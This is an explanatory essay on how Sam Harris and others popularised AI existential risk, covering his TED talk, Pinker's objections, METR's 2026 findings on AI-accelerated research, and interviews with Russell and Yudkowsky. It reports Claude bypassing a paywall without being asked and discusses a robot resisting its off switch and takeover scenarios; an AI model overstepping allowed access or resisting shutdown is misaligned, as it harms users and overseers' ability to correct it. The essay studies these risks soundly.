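# The Intellectual Dark Web and its role in popularising AI existential risk

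## What was the Intellectual Dark Web, and was AI one of its concerns?

The Intellectual Dark Web (IDW) was a loose group of podcasters, academics and commentators who became prominent in the late 2010s, mostly by attacking political correctness and identity politics. It had no manifesto or formal membership. For the most part, AI was not one of the group's causes, at least while the name was in use. But most accounts of the group include Sam Harris, a neuroscientist, author and podcaster who also did a good deal to popularise the idea that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Two other members also discussed AI, and one of them eventually came close to sharing Harris's worry.

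### The name and the people

Eric Weinstein, a mathematician who was then managing director of the billionaire Peter Thiel's investment firm, Thiel Capital, coined the name "Intellectual Dark Web" as a half-joke. He used it on Harris's podcast in 2017 for people, including himself and Harris, who were bypassing the established media and publishing online. The name plays on the "dark web", a part of the internet reachable only with special software, but the IDW's members published openly, and their shows were among the most popular in their field.

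The group's best-known story of persecution is that of Weinstein's brother Bret, a biologist at Evergreen State College in Washington State. In 2017 Bret objected to a college event whose organisers asked white students and staff to stay off campus for a day. Students confronted him, and videos of the confrontation spread. He and his wife Heather Heying, also a biologist at Evergreen, left the college and found a national audience.

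On 8 May 2018, the New York Times made the label famous with a long profile, *Meet the Renegades of the Intellectual Dark Web* (Weiss, 2018). Weiss began at a dinner in Los Angeles with Harris, Eric Weinstein and the comedian Dave Rubin, and listed the unorthodox views one would hear there: that men and women differ biologically in fundamental ways, that free speech is under siege, and that identity politics is tearing America apart. The list does not include AI. Weiss also credited the group with three shared qualities, which The Daily Beast's *Is Bari Weiss Embarrassed by the Intellectual Dark Web?*, a hostile retrospective from 2024, summarises as civil argument about divisive subjects, indifference to what was politically convenient, and expulsion from institutions hostile to unorthodox thought. These qualities describe how people argued and how institutions treated them, so someone could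 have all three without holding any opinion about technology.

Besides the Weinsteins, Weiss named about a dozen people. Harris was already known as one of the "New Atheists", writers who attacked religion in the 2000s. Jordan Peterson, a psychology professor at the University of Toronto, rose to fame in 2016 by opposing a Canadian bill against discrimination based on gender identity, and later wrote a bestselling self-help book. Joe Rogan, a comedian, hosted the most popular podcast in the United States, which covered AI among a great many other subjects. Others included the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and Claire Lehmann, who founded the online magazine Quillette. Arc Digital's *What Happened to the Intellectual Dark Web?* found that these varied figures shared a stated commitment to open debate, a willingness to challenge progressive orthodoxies, and success in reaching a huge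 audience online.

### Where the worry about AI came from

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument for it rests on three ideas. A *superintelligence* is an AI much more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. An *intelligence explosion*, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, is the rapid progress that might follow once machines can improve themselves. Each improved machine would be better at making the next improvement, so machines would soon far surpass humans. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. The argument is that if superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to align it, it will pursue goals that nobody chose.

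Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart AI systems with strange drives wouldn't have to hate us to kill us. They would rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect".

These ideas reached the public mainly through the rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong and the writings of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. By January 2015, before Eric Weinstein had coined the name "Intellectual Dark Web", the vocabulary was already circulating among well-known intellectuals. Nearly 200 of them answered that year's question from the website Edge.org, which was about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints the prompt,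 which credits "Superintelligence" to Bostrom and includes the phrase "existential risks".

### A map of the culture war

Four months after Weiss's profile, Limberg and Barnes (2018), in *The Memetic Tribes Of Culture War 2.0*, tried to chart all the factions then fighting over American culture. They defined a "memetic tribe" as a group that tries to impose its view of reality, and the morals that go with it, on everyone else. Their chart describes 33 tribes under the same nine headings. Four of them matter here: the IDW itself; the "Sorters", their name for Peterson's mostly young and male following; the New Atheists; and the "Rationalist Diaspora", the community around LessWrong.

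| | Intellectual Dark Web | Sorters | New Atheists | Rationalist Diaspora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ("telos") | Considered free speech | Aim towards the highest good | Objective truth in a post-religious world | Overcoming bias |
| Sacred values | Free speech, viewpoint diversity, intellectual humility | Free speech, responsibility, truth | Objectivity, secularity, freethought | Rationality |
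| Identity ("master status") | Intellectual heterodox | An individual | Atheist | Applied rationalist |
| **Existential threat** | **Intellectual orthodoxy** | **Loss of free speech** | **Return of religiosity and irrationality** | **Unfriendly AI** |
| Opponents | Social justice activists | Social justice activists, #MeToo | Christian Right, Sorters | Social justice activists, neoreactionaries |
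| Meeting places ("campfire") | Twitter, Quillette, podcasts | Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, campuses | Debates, YouTube | LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, meetups |
| Chieftains | Bret Weinstein, Dave Rubin, Claire Lehmann | Jordan Peterson | Richard Dawkins, Sam Harris, Christopher Hitchens | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Robin Hanson |
| Mental models | Viewpoint diversity, intellectual humility, tribalism | Dominance hierarchies, "sort yourself out", meta-hero | Spectrum of theistic probability, logical fallacies | Bayes' theorem, effective altruism, cognitive biases |
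| Forebears | Heterodox Academy | Carl Jung, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, Jean Piaget | Bertrand Russell, Charles Darwin | Thomas Bayes, I. J. Good |

Limberg and Barnes use the heading "existential threat" for whatever haunts a tribe and makes its members feel that they must band together to survive, not for human extinction. For Occupy, the 2011 protest movement against the banks, they entered a police crackdown. For the "Post-Rationalists", an offshoot of the rationalists, they entered the uninterestingness of other people's worldviews. The entry for the IDW therefore means that, as Limberg and Barnes saw them, its members were held together by a fear of conformity. It doesn't mean that they had considered the extinction argument and rejected it. The rationalists are the only one of the 33 tribes whose entry is a kind of AI, and their case is unusual because what binds the tribe is also a supposed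 threat to everybody.

In the other rows, the IDW and the rationalists share only one entry, their opponents on the activist left. They have no chieftains or forebears in common and gather in different places.

The chart and its accompanying essay classify Harris differently. The chart lists him as a chieftain only of the New Atheists, whose opponents include Peterson's followers, and as a forebear of the "Street Epistemologists", a related tribe of atheist activists. In the essay, Limberg and Barnes call him a chieftain of both the New Atheists and the IDW. One man can lead two tribes, and each row has room for only three names, so his absence from the IDW's row means little. Their comparison of the tribes is more suggestive. They pick the New Atheists as the group that resembles the rationalists, because both prize rationality. If that is right, Harris's interest in AI fits his older allegiance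 to the New Atheists better than his newer one to the IDW.

The chart is based on the judgement of two observers, without a survey or count of what people talked about, and they warned that it could not be exhaustive or final. They also tried to describe each tribe in words its own members would accept, so the chart helps show what the groups saw as their purpose, but it is poor evidence of what individuals believed privately or discussed only occasionally.

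### What the members thought about technology

Eric Weinstein had his own theory about dangerous software, which he called "artificial outelligence". He posted a definition on 23 May 2017, preserved in The Portal Wiki's *Artificial Outelligence*, that roughly describes a program with no intelligence of its own that evolves by exploiting the minds it fools. He took the idea from orchids. In a talk for Big Think, he described a species whose lower petal resembles a female insect. The male pollinates the plant when he tries to mate with the petal, so the plant doesn't need to make nectar. Orchids with more convincing petals fool more males and leave more offspring, so the insects' poor judgement gradually improves the lure, even though the plant has no brain.

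Weinstein argued that software could go the same way, because it is the only human invention that can reproduce. Programs can launch copies of themselves, and digital money such as Bitcoin could supply the reward. The programs that fooled people best would multiply, until we had bred something we could not easily switch off.

By Weinstein's own account, selection needs variation, heritability and differential success, but a program that only launches identical copies of itself has no variation. He pointed to self-modifying code as the missing element. In a conversation with the astronomer Avi Loeb on 5 March 2025, he offered a more practical version, in which people reward a machine-learning model by telling it that it is doing well and punish it by switching to a competitor. That kind of selection clearly can happen, but it depends on companies choosing which models to build and keep, so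 it is much easier to interrupt than the orchid's.

In the Big Think talk, Eric Weinstein said "In this framework I don't see an existential risk", and he thought that his friends who feared machine intelligence as humanity's last invention probably need not worry. In AI Podcast Clips' *Eric Weinstein*, taken from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he asked why people were waiting to be terrified by general AI when artificial life was terrifying enough and already here. He did not dismiss the larger problem, though, and hoped that a dumb but parasitic program might be a "warning shot" that would get people to put more effort into it. He agreed with the extinction argument that software could slip out of human control, but disagreed about how clever it would need to be and how bad the result would be.

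His other theme was that progress had stalled. On 28 June 2023 he gave a 96-minute interview to the British podcast TRIGGERnometry. The chapter list in TRIGGERnometry's *Eric Weinstein* starts with what is wrong with physics, moves to whether science has stagnated and why society innovates so little, and only then comes to AI: how quickly it will take over, whether AI art is art, and a coming shortage of work. The author of *Eric Weinstein’s Interview with TRIGGERnometry* also picked out the need for a new economic model. A list of topics shows emphasis and not argument, but the emphasis is on growth, jobs and institutions. (Someone can think that physics moves too slowly and AI too fast. It is just not the usual starting point for a campaign of caution.)

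Bret Weinstein came much closer to the extinction worry, though late. On 15 August 2024 he appeared on a popular British interview podcast, in The Diary Of A CEO's *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out* (2024), which its producers advertised as covering "the 5 existential threats of AI" alongside nuclear war and the sun. According to Summify's *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out*, a machine-made summary and so only a rough guide, he started with two dangers familiar to readers of Bostrom: an AI that comes to see humans as competitors, and the "paperclip problem", in which a machine causes catastrophe by following a badly specified order, such as to make as many paperclips as possible. He then discussed malicious people with better tools, convincing fakes that leave nobody sure what is true, and changes in how people relate to one another.

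All of these rested on an evolutionary idea he calls "hyper-novelty", that the world now changes faster than human beings can adapt to it. He counts AI as one case of this, along with processed food and pornography. The extinction argument depends on what a superintelligence would do, but most of Weinstein's argument would hold even if AI never became superintelligent. His other appearances tend to have a similar emphasis. He debated the loss of jobs to AI agents in DOAC's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE*, and on his own show, in DarkHorse Podcast's *What AI Will Do to Humanity*, the subjects were suffering, dependency and truth. By the summer of 2024, ChatGPT had been public for well over a year and a half and fear of AI was ordinary news, so Weinstein was joining a discussion that others had started.

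Peterson's warnings were political. He built his following on free speech and personal responsibility, and by 2024, The Daily Beast reported, he was warning that global elites were using climate change as an excuse to depopulate the planet. AI is not among the fears the article lists. This is weak evidence about his view of language models or any other technology, since the article set out to gather his most extreme claims. But it is consistent with Limberg and Barnes's account of his followers, in which their main fear was the loss of free speech.

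### The argument about its politics

AI may have been marginal to the IDW. The IDW's critics and defenders agreed that the central question was whether it was a group of open-minded dissidents or a branch of the right.

Eric Weinstein defended the IDW to Weiss by saying it arose because activists, institutions and journalists kept mislabelling perfectly reasonable intellectuals. A critic in the libertarian magazine Reason was unimpressed, arguing in *The 'Intellectual Dark Web' Is Just Rehashing Old P.C. Controversies* that Americans had been fighting about sex differences and campus speech for decades, that Harris had been controversial for most of his career, and that these supposed outcasts had enormous followings. Writing in Vox in May 2018, the political scientist Henry Farrell granted that they felt marginalised, but attributed this to a sharp fall in their relative status. He wrote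 that "silenced" was not a plausible word for Harris. That point is hard to dispute, but his explanation about status is a claim about motives and would be difficult to test.

Reason's critic also observed that stories of left-wing folly united the audience and brought in clicks and speaking invitations. This may help explain why AI remained a marginal topic, since a machine that destroys the world by accident fits poorly into such stories. Harris could devote hours of his podcast to the subject, but it offered little to hosts whose listeners had come to hear about campus activists.

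Finlayson (2021), in *Neoliberalism, the Alt-Right and the Intellectual Dark Web*, took the critique further, placing the IDW within a family of online ideologies that runs from mainstream conservatism to white nationalism. He argued that these ideologies share a belief that inequality is natural and scientifically proven, and a hostility to liberals for denying it. He also noted that Peterson and the white nationalist Richard Spencer had both appeared on the same YouTube channel to discuss IQ, so a viewer could easily pass from one to the other. Finlayson added that the two men differ politically, an important caveat because appearing on the same channel is weak evidence of what either believes. Among the neighbouring movements he described, the "neoreactionaries" have strong views on AI. They want to replace liberal democracy with rule by a technological elite, and they look forward to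 an order of artificial intelligences as humanity's salvation, which is close to the opposite of Harris's position.

Several members of the group answered this criticism by sharing an article in which the writer Libby Emmons argued that they were mostly classical liberals, left politically homeless when the left turned progressive, and that they served no ideology. A reply came from Quillette, a magazine associated with the group, in April 2019. *Caricaturing the Left Doesn’t Benefit the Intellectual Dark Web* pointed out that classical liberalism is itself an ideology. It accepted that Rubin and Peterson differed from many conservatives on questions such as gay marriage and abortion. But it argued that the dividing line had moved to identity, privilege and structural oppression, and that on those questions the IDW stood together on one side. This seems to me the best account of the dispute,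 because it explains how members could sincerely see themselves as politically diverse even though critics saw them as a bloc.

### The break-up

Weiss ended her profile hoping that the group would keep away from "cranks, grifters and bigots", but within three years its members were falling out over this issue.

Harris's departure was the most public and possibly the first. After the presidential election of November 2020, with Donald Trump alleging fraud, he told his listeners that he was handing in his "imaginary membership card to this imaginary organization". He said the label had always been tongue-in-cheek and that only a willingness to discuss difficult topics in public had connected the people under it. Arc Digital quotes him as saying that some of them were now "sounding fairly bonkers". Disagreement over Covid-19 vaccines widened the split. Bret Weinstein later promoted an estimate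 that mRNA vaccines had killed 17 million people, and Rogan gave him a platform. According to UnHerd's *Sam Harris has dumped the Intellectual Dark Web* (2023), Harris complained of a "new religion of contrarianism and conspiracy thinking" among his former allies.

One of Harris's arguments in that quarrel resembles his reasoning about AI. On a podcast in 2023, he asked listeners to suppose that the next pathogen was airborne and killed three-quarters of the people it infected, and that a prominent guest on Rogan's show was telling people to refuse an effective vaccine. He had been worrying about this scenario since Covid. Many listeners found the hypothetical absurd. Harris was asking them to judge a way of thinking by its results in the worst case, and much of his old audience did not want to do that.

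Weiss acknowledged in a January 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis that the IDW had "unraveled". Harris's concern with AI did not depend on the group, as he had given his TED talk on the subject in 2016, before the group had a name.

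## What did Sam Harris argue in his 2016 TED talk, and does the argument hold?

In his June 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris mainly argued that superintelligence will arrive unless some disaster stops technical progress first, and that even a slight mismatch between its goals and ours could destroy us. He argued well for the first claim but said much less in support of the second, which drew most of his critics' objections.

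### The talk

Harris began by arguing that people don't fear AI as they should. He predicted that most of his audience would find the destruction of humanity by AI "kind of cool", whereas nobody would enjoy hearing that their grandchildren were likely to starve. He admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion either.

He then asked the audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, computers permanently stop improving. He thought only a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, could cause this, because intelligence is so valuable. Behind the second, machines keep improving until they are smarter than people and start to improve themselves, which risks Good's intelligence explosion. Harris said the train had left the station, "and there's no brake to pull", and he gave little time to a third possibility, that people agree to slow down.

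Harris feared that machines, conscious or not, might treat us the way we treat ants, though he did not expect them to be malicious. We don't hate ants, and we sometimes step over them on the pavement, but we wipe them out without a qualm when they are in the way of a new building.

Anyone who doubted that superintelligence was coming, he said, had to reject one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains are made of atoms and manage general intelligence, so other arrangements of atoms could too.
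2. We will keep improving our intelligent machines, because we want to cure diseases, understand economies and so on.
3. Humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris imagined a line running from a chicken, through ordinary people, to the mathematician John von Neumann, and argued that it very probably continues far beyond him.

Harris also worried about what could happen even if the machine did exactly what its makers intended. It could end most physical and intellectual work, and under present economic arrangements a few trillionaires might flourish while everyone else was "free to starve". Russia or China might also panic if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy such a machine, since whoever had it could win any war.

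The most common reassurance Harris heard from AI researchers was that superintelligent AI was 50 or 100 years away. One had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called this reasoning a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. He borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which an alien civilisation sends a message saying that it will arrive in 50 years and that we should get ready. Harris argued that we would not wait calmly.

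Harris had been told that superintelligent machines would share our values because we would graft the machines onto our brains. He answered that people usually settle a technology's safety before putting it inside their heads. He also argued that building a superintelligence alone looks easier than also completing the neuroscience needed to merge with it, so companies in a race would probably build it alone first.

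Harris admitted he had no solution, but he proposed something like a Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the atomic bomb) to avoid an AI arms race and align AI with human interests.

### The arithmetic

Harris's most striking numbers come from a single comparison. Electronic circuits, he said, run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would think a million times faster than they do. A million weeks is about 19,000 years, which he rounded to 20,000. That is how much intellectual work he expected the machine to do in a week. Six months at the same speed is 500,000 years, so he concluded that a six-month lead in the race would be worth at least that much. (He told the story again after the release of GPT-4, in The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, but there the 20,000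 years took two weeks. At a millionfold speed, two weeks would be more like 38,000.)

Harris's multiplication is correct, but his factor of a million compares the speed of components, not of thought. A transistor switches far faster than a neuron fires, but the speed of thought also depends on how many steps each thought takes and how quickly data can move around the machine. If an artificial mind needed a thousand times as many sequential steps as a brain, it would be only a thousand times faster than us. Its owners could run many copies at once, but a million teams working for one week can't do everything that one team could do in 19,000 years, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

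Many projects also depend on physical processes that take time. If 1% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, faster thinking cannot finish it more than a hundred times sooner. The computer scientist Ramez Naam made a similar point about self-improvement. A superintelligent AI might design a better chip in an instant, but somebody would still have to build the factory, supply it with energy and materials, and make the chip.

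AI research needs computing power to test ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, the speed of progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so a team that thought a million times faster, with the same computers, would make progress a thousand times faster. Harris's week would yield 19 years of progress instead of 19,000, and the six-month lead would yield 500 years of progress.

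Cotra did not design the model for such extremes, and she noted that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would lower the numbers further. But people could hardly supervise a machine that made 19 years of progress every week, so Harris's conclusion doesn't depend on the full million-fold speedup.

### From superintelligence to danger

Davey (2016) summarised the talk for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, Davey wrote that the three assumptions are enough to recognise "the inevitability of superintelligent AI". This is a fair account of the argument, which stops at inevitability. Someone could accept that superintelligence is inevitable and still expect it to be harmless.

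Even the case for inevitability has a small flaw. Harris said that the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress is enough, but improvements that keep shrinking can go on forever without passing a limit, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. The human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't prove that our engineering methods will reach it. This was a serious reason for doubt in 2016, though it is a much weaker one now.

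To get from superintelligence to danger, Harris needed a further premise: that the machine's goals will diverge from ours in ways that matter, and that we will find them hard to set or correct. The ants illustrate this premise but do not prove it. Ants did not design human beings, choose what we would want or test us before letting us loose. The comparison shows what a powerful and indifferent creature might do, without giving a reason to expect indifference. Russell's aliens have the same limitation, since they too would arrive with goals that we had no part in choosing. (As an argument for starting preparations early, which is how Harris used it, the analogy works better.)

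Harris tried to fill the gap in the later interview. He argued that there must be a vast number of possible superhuman minds, and more ways to build one that is unaligned with human wellbeing than one that is aligned. He also offered a better analogy than the ants to people who thought we would be safe because we had built the machine. He imagined that dogs had invented us to look after them. This would have worked well for most dogs for about 10,000 years. But if a virus that killed 90% of its human victims began to jump from dogs to people, we might kill every dog, and the dogs would never know why.

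Harris's dog analogy addresses the objection that makers can trust what they make. His claim that bad designs outnumber good ones is weaker, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Far more aircraft designs would crash than fly, yet airliners rarely crash. The argument depends on whether developers can reliably find the good designs and notice their mistakes in time, which Harris discussed at greater length with Russell, Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

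### Pinker's objections

The best-known critic of the whole idea was the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who was also linked to the IDW. Limberg and Barnes put him among the chieftains of the "Optimists", a tribe that believes in progress through reason and science and fears a retreat into populism and fundamentalism. Pinker stated his main objection more than a year before Harris's talk, in his answer to Edge.org's question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He gave a longer version in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

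Pinker argued that humans like to dominate one another because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed machine need not have that urge. He compared the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. Shermer (2017) quoted Pinker in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* to support the view that doomsday scenarios rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence.

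This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but Harris had already said that he did not expect machines to turn malevolent. A builder can destroy an anthill without wishing to rule over ants. Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence also implies that a machine won't be kind merely because it is brilliant. Harris made much the same point when he called it "quite a gamble" to expect a superintelligence to acquire a kind of sainthood.

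Pinker also denied that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of. He saw it as a collection of gadgets, each suited to particular problems, and said that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, not from running a program faster. If he is right, Harris's line from the chicken to von Neumann is misleading. Harris had partly answered this in the talk, where the fast researchers he imagined were no more intelligent than ordinary scientists. In the interview he added that each narrow AI is already superhuman at its own task, so a general system built from the same abilities would be superhuman from the start. Pinker was right that no machine will be omniscient, but the danger requires only a machine that is better than people at the skills that bring power, such as scientific research and strategy.

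Steven Pinker and Elon Musk quarrelled publicly in 2018 over the same distinction between narrow and general AI. Pinker thought it a bit hypocritical of Musk to warn about AI while his company built self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter that a car is narrow AI and that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker could not tell it from general AI (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*).

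Pinker's most serious objection was that the alignment scenarios are self-refuting. They assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that an AI able to rewire brains could not work out what its makers meant by a simple instruction. Pinker counted interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence.

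The second half of this conflicts with Pinker's own first objection, which insisted that intelligence and motivation are separate. Understanding what people want is a matter of intelligence, but acting on it is a matter of motivation, so a con man may understand his victims perfectly and still cheat them.

The half about testing is harder to answer. Pinker expected engineers to develop AI in small steps and correct it as they went. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Harris used Russell to argue the opposite, and his talk offers two replies. He argued that companies in a race will do whatever is easiest, and that with a machine that can change itself "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right". Bridges stay up partly because engineers have studied the ones that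 fell. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers will learn enough from the failures of weak systems before they build one whose failure would kill everyone.

Pinker kept his view after chatbots arrived. In remarks posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that believers in the threat make "one dubious assumption after another". Harris's three assumptions are not especially dubious, and the complaint applies more to the premises about goals and second chances that Harris also needed.

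### The talk in late 2026

Harris said in 2016 that progress in AI only had to continue, and it has continued quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that the model behind the original ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could complete tasks that would take a human programmer about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that would take about 12 hours, more than a thousand times as long. In 2018 Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build a general AI, but OpenAI and DeepMind already were.

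He had also seen "no signs of foom", a joking name for runaway self-improvement, but some signs have since appeared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark measure showed a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

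METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, but it was less sure of the rest. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, and messy real-world work may not have sped up as much as tasks that a computer can grade. Outsiders can't check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the result was higher than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

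This is the beginning of the process behind Harris's second door, though he had imagined a millionfold speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated that doubling overall progress might require AI to speed up the researchers' own work about tenfold. She compared this to a bubble in which they live through ten days for each day outside. Humans also remain necessary. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

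Harris was largely right about racing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, when his own company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could accelerate other developers, which is how a company in a race would reason. Harris even underestimated the pressure to race. He told The Diary Of A CEO that he and others in AI safety had expected labs to keep powerful systems off the internet and agonise over whether to release them. Instead, companies connected them to the internet and sold them to millions of people.

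Harris's 2016 claim that there is no brake to pull is less certain than he suggested. Amodei's appeal shows that at least one leading developer wants one, and Harris now takes the possibility seriously. His April 2026 podcast episode, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, covered the race between the labs and the prospects for coordination between the United States and China. His prediction that rumours of a breakthrough could make the species "go berserk" remains untested, as does his claim that a six-month lead would decide everything.

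The premise about goals has been only partly tested. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, bypassed a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts from Georgia, without anyone asking it to. This is the sort of unwanted shortcut that Pinker expected intelligence to prevent. It is also far less serious than treating people like ants, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. Nobody has yet built the machine Harris described, which could stop its makers from correcting such a mistake.

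## What did Harris's interviews with Russell, Yudkowsky and Bostrom add?

The interviews covered much of what Harris's TED talk had left out. Stuart Russell explained how a machine could do harm by pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the makers might not be able to give it any goal they chose. Nick Bostrom discussed why extinction would be so much worse than other disasters, and what the world might have to do to avoid it. All three appeared on Harris's podcast, Making Sense (originally Waking Up), between November 2016 and March 2019.

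Harris's TED talk lasted 14 minutes, while his conversation with Yudkowsky lasted more than two hours. The longer format gave Harris time to bring up objections from earlier guests and Yudkowsky time to correct Harris's version of the argument.

### Russell and the unsure machine

Harris interviewed Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, in an episode titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Harris had already used Russell's alien analogy in his TED talk, so they started from much the same position.

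Russell worries about a method that most of his field took for granted, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. But people can't list everything they care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and didn't exclude his food. A machine told only to cure cancer as fast as possible would have no reason to spare the patients on whom it tested treatments. The better it was at its job, the more it would sacrifice whatever the objective left out. In a later paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell wrote that for this reason the method would become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications.

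Switching the machine off might not be easy. Russell often points out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that, even without a survival instinct.

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure of what people want. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, his own TED talk five months after the podcast, Russell (2017) proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It doesn't know those preferences at first and learns about them from what people do. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine learns that it was about to do something they would dislike.

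A made-up example shows why such a machine would leave the switch alone. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Switching itself off is worth 0. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so if those were its only choices, it would go ahead. But if it lets the owner decide, the bad cases count as 0 instead of −30, and the average rises to 8. In general, if U is the plan's true value to the owner, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than 0 or the average of U.

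This works only if the owner is a decent judge. If the owner made the right call half the time, the value of deferring would fall to 1, and the robot would do better to ignore them. The robot also has to stay uncertain about people's preferences. Once it is sure of them, it gains nothing by asking, so if it has learned the wrong ones, the off switch no longer protects anybody. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people want, since someone who wants to quit smoking may still smoke.

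A more basic difficulty is that engineers mostly don't write an objective, certain or uncertain, into a modern AI system. They reward good results during training, and the resulting system need not contain an explicit goal for it to be uncertain about. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in his interview just over a year later.

### Yudkowsky and the goal nobody chose

Yudkowsky's episode of Making Sense, *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, came out on 6 February 2018, and MIRI published the complete transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). Early on, Yudkowsky, who believes he invented the paperclip example, corrected the popular version, in which somebody orders a machine to make paperclips. He said that nobody at Google was dumb enough to give such an order. Unlike Midas, who got what he asked for, the researchers he had in mind would try to give a machine a sensible goal,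 fail for technical reasons, and end up with one whose goal was something as worthless as making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

Yudkowsky defended the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People who respect intelligence find this hard to believe, because they expect a brilliant machine to notice that paperclips are pointless. In reply, he imagined a being from another dimension offering our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. We would get very good at making paperclips, and we would also keep growing food, research better methods and defend ourselves against anyone who threatened production. This reasoning doesn't depend on why we want the paperclips, so a machine whose ultimate goal was paperclips could reason just as well.

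Harris has long argued that moral truths are facts about the wellbeing of conscious creatures, and he told Yudkowsky that the distinction between "is" and "ought" was ultimately specious. If he is right, one might expect a superintelligence to discover morality as it discovers physics, and to behave accordingly. Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximiser only has to answer factual questions, such as which course of action would produce the most paperclips. It could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips, because nothing makes it act on that knowledge. Harris agreed that such minds could exist. A person can therefore believe in objective moral facts, as Harris does, and still fear a machine that ignores them.

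Harris also raised the view of the physicist David Deutsch, an earlier guest, who thinks that our AIs will be like our descendants and will inherit our values and improve on them. Yudkowsky first argued against the idea that this could be true by definition. Harris objected, fairly, that Deutsch did not call a destructive AI impossible. Deutsch thought it unlikely because people would have to be incredibly stupid to build one. Yudkowsky then turned to the orthogonality thesis, but that shows only that a bad machine is possible, which does not answer Deutsch's claim that one is unlikely.

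A better answer came later, and it involved strawberries. Yudkowsky said that at least 90% of the difficulty of alignment is already present in the task of putting two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, without destroying the world. The task raises no deep moral question, but a machine would have to invent new biotechnology to do it. He doubted that current training methods could reliably give so capable a machine that goal or any other. The main method, gradient descent, adjusts a network bit by bit so that it scores better. Natural selection shaped humans in a comparable way, and what it scored was how many copies of their genes they left. Yet people have hundreds of goals, and maximising copies of their genes isn't one of them. (Contraception is the usual example.)

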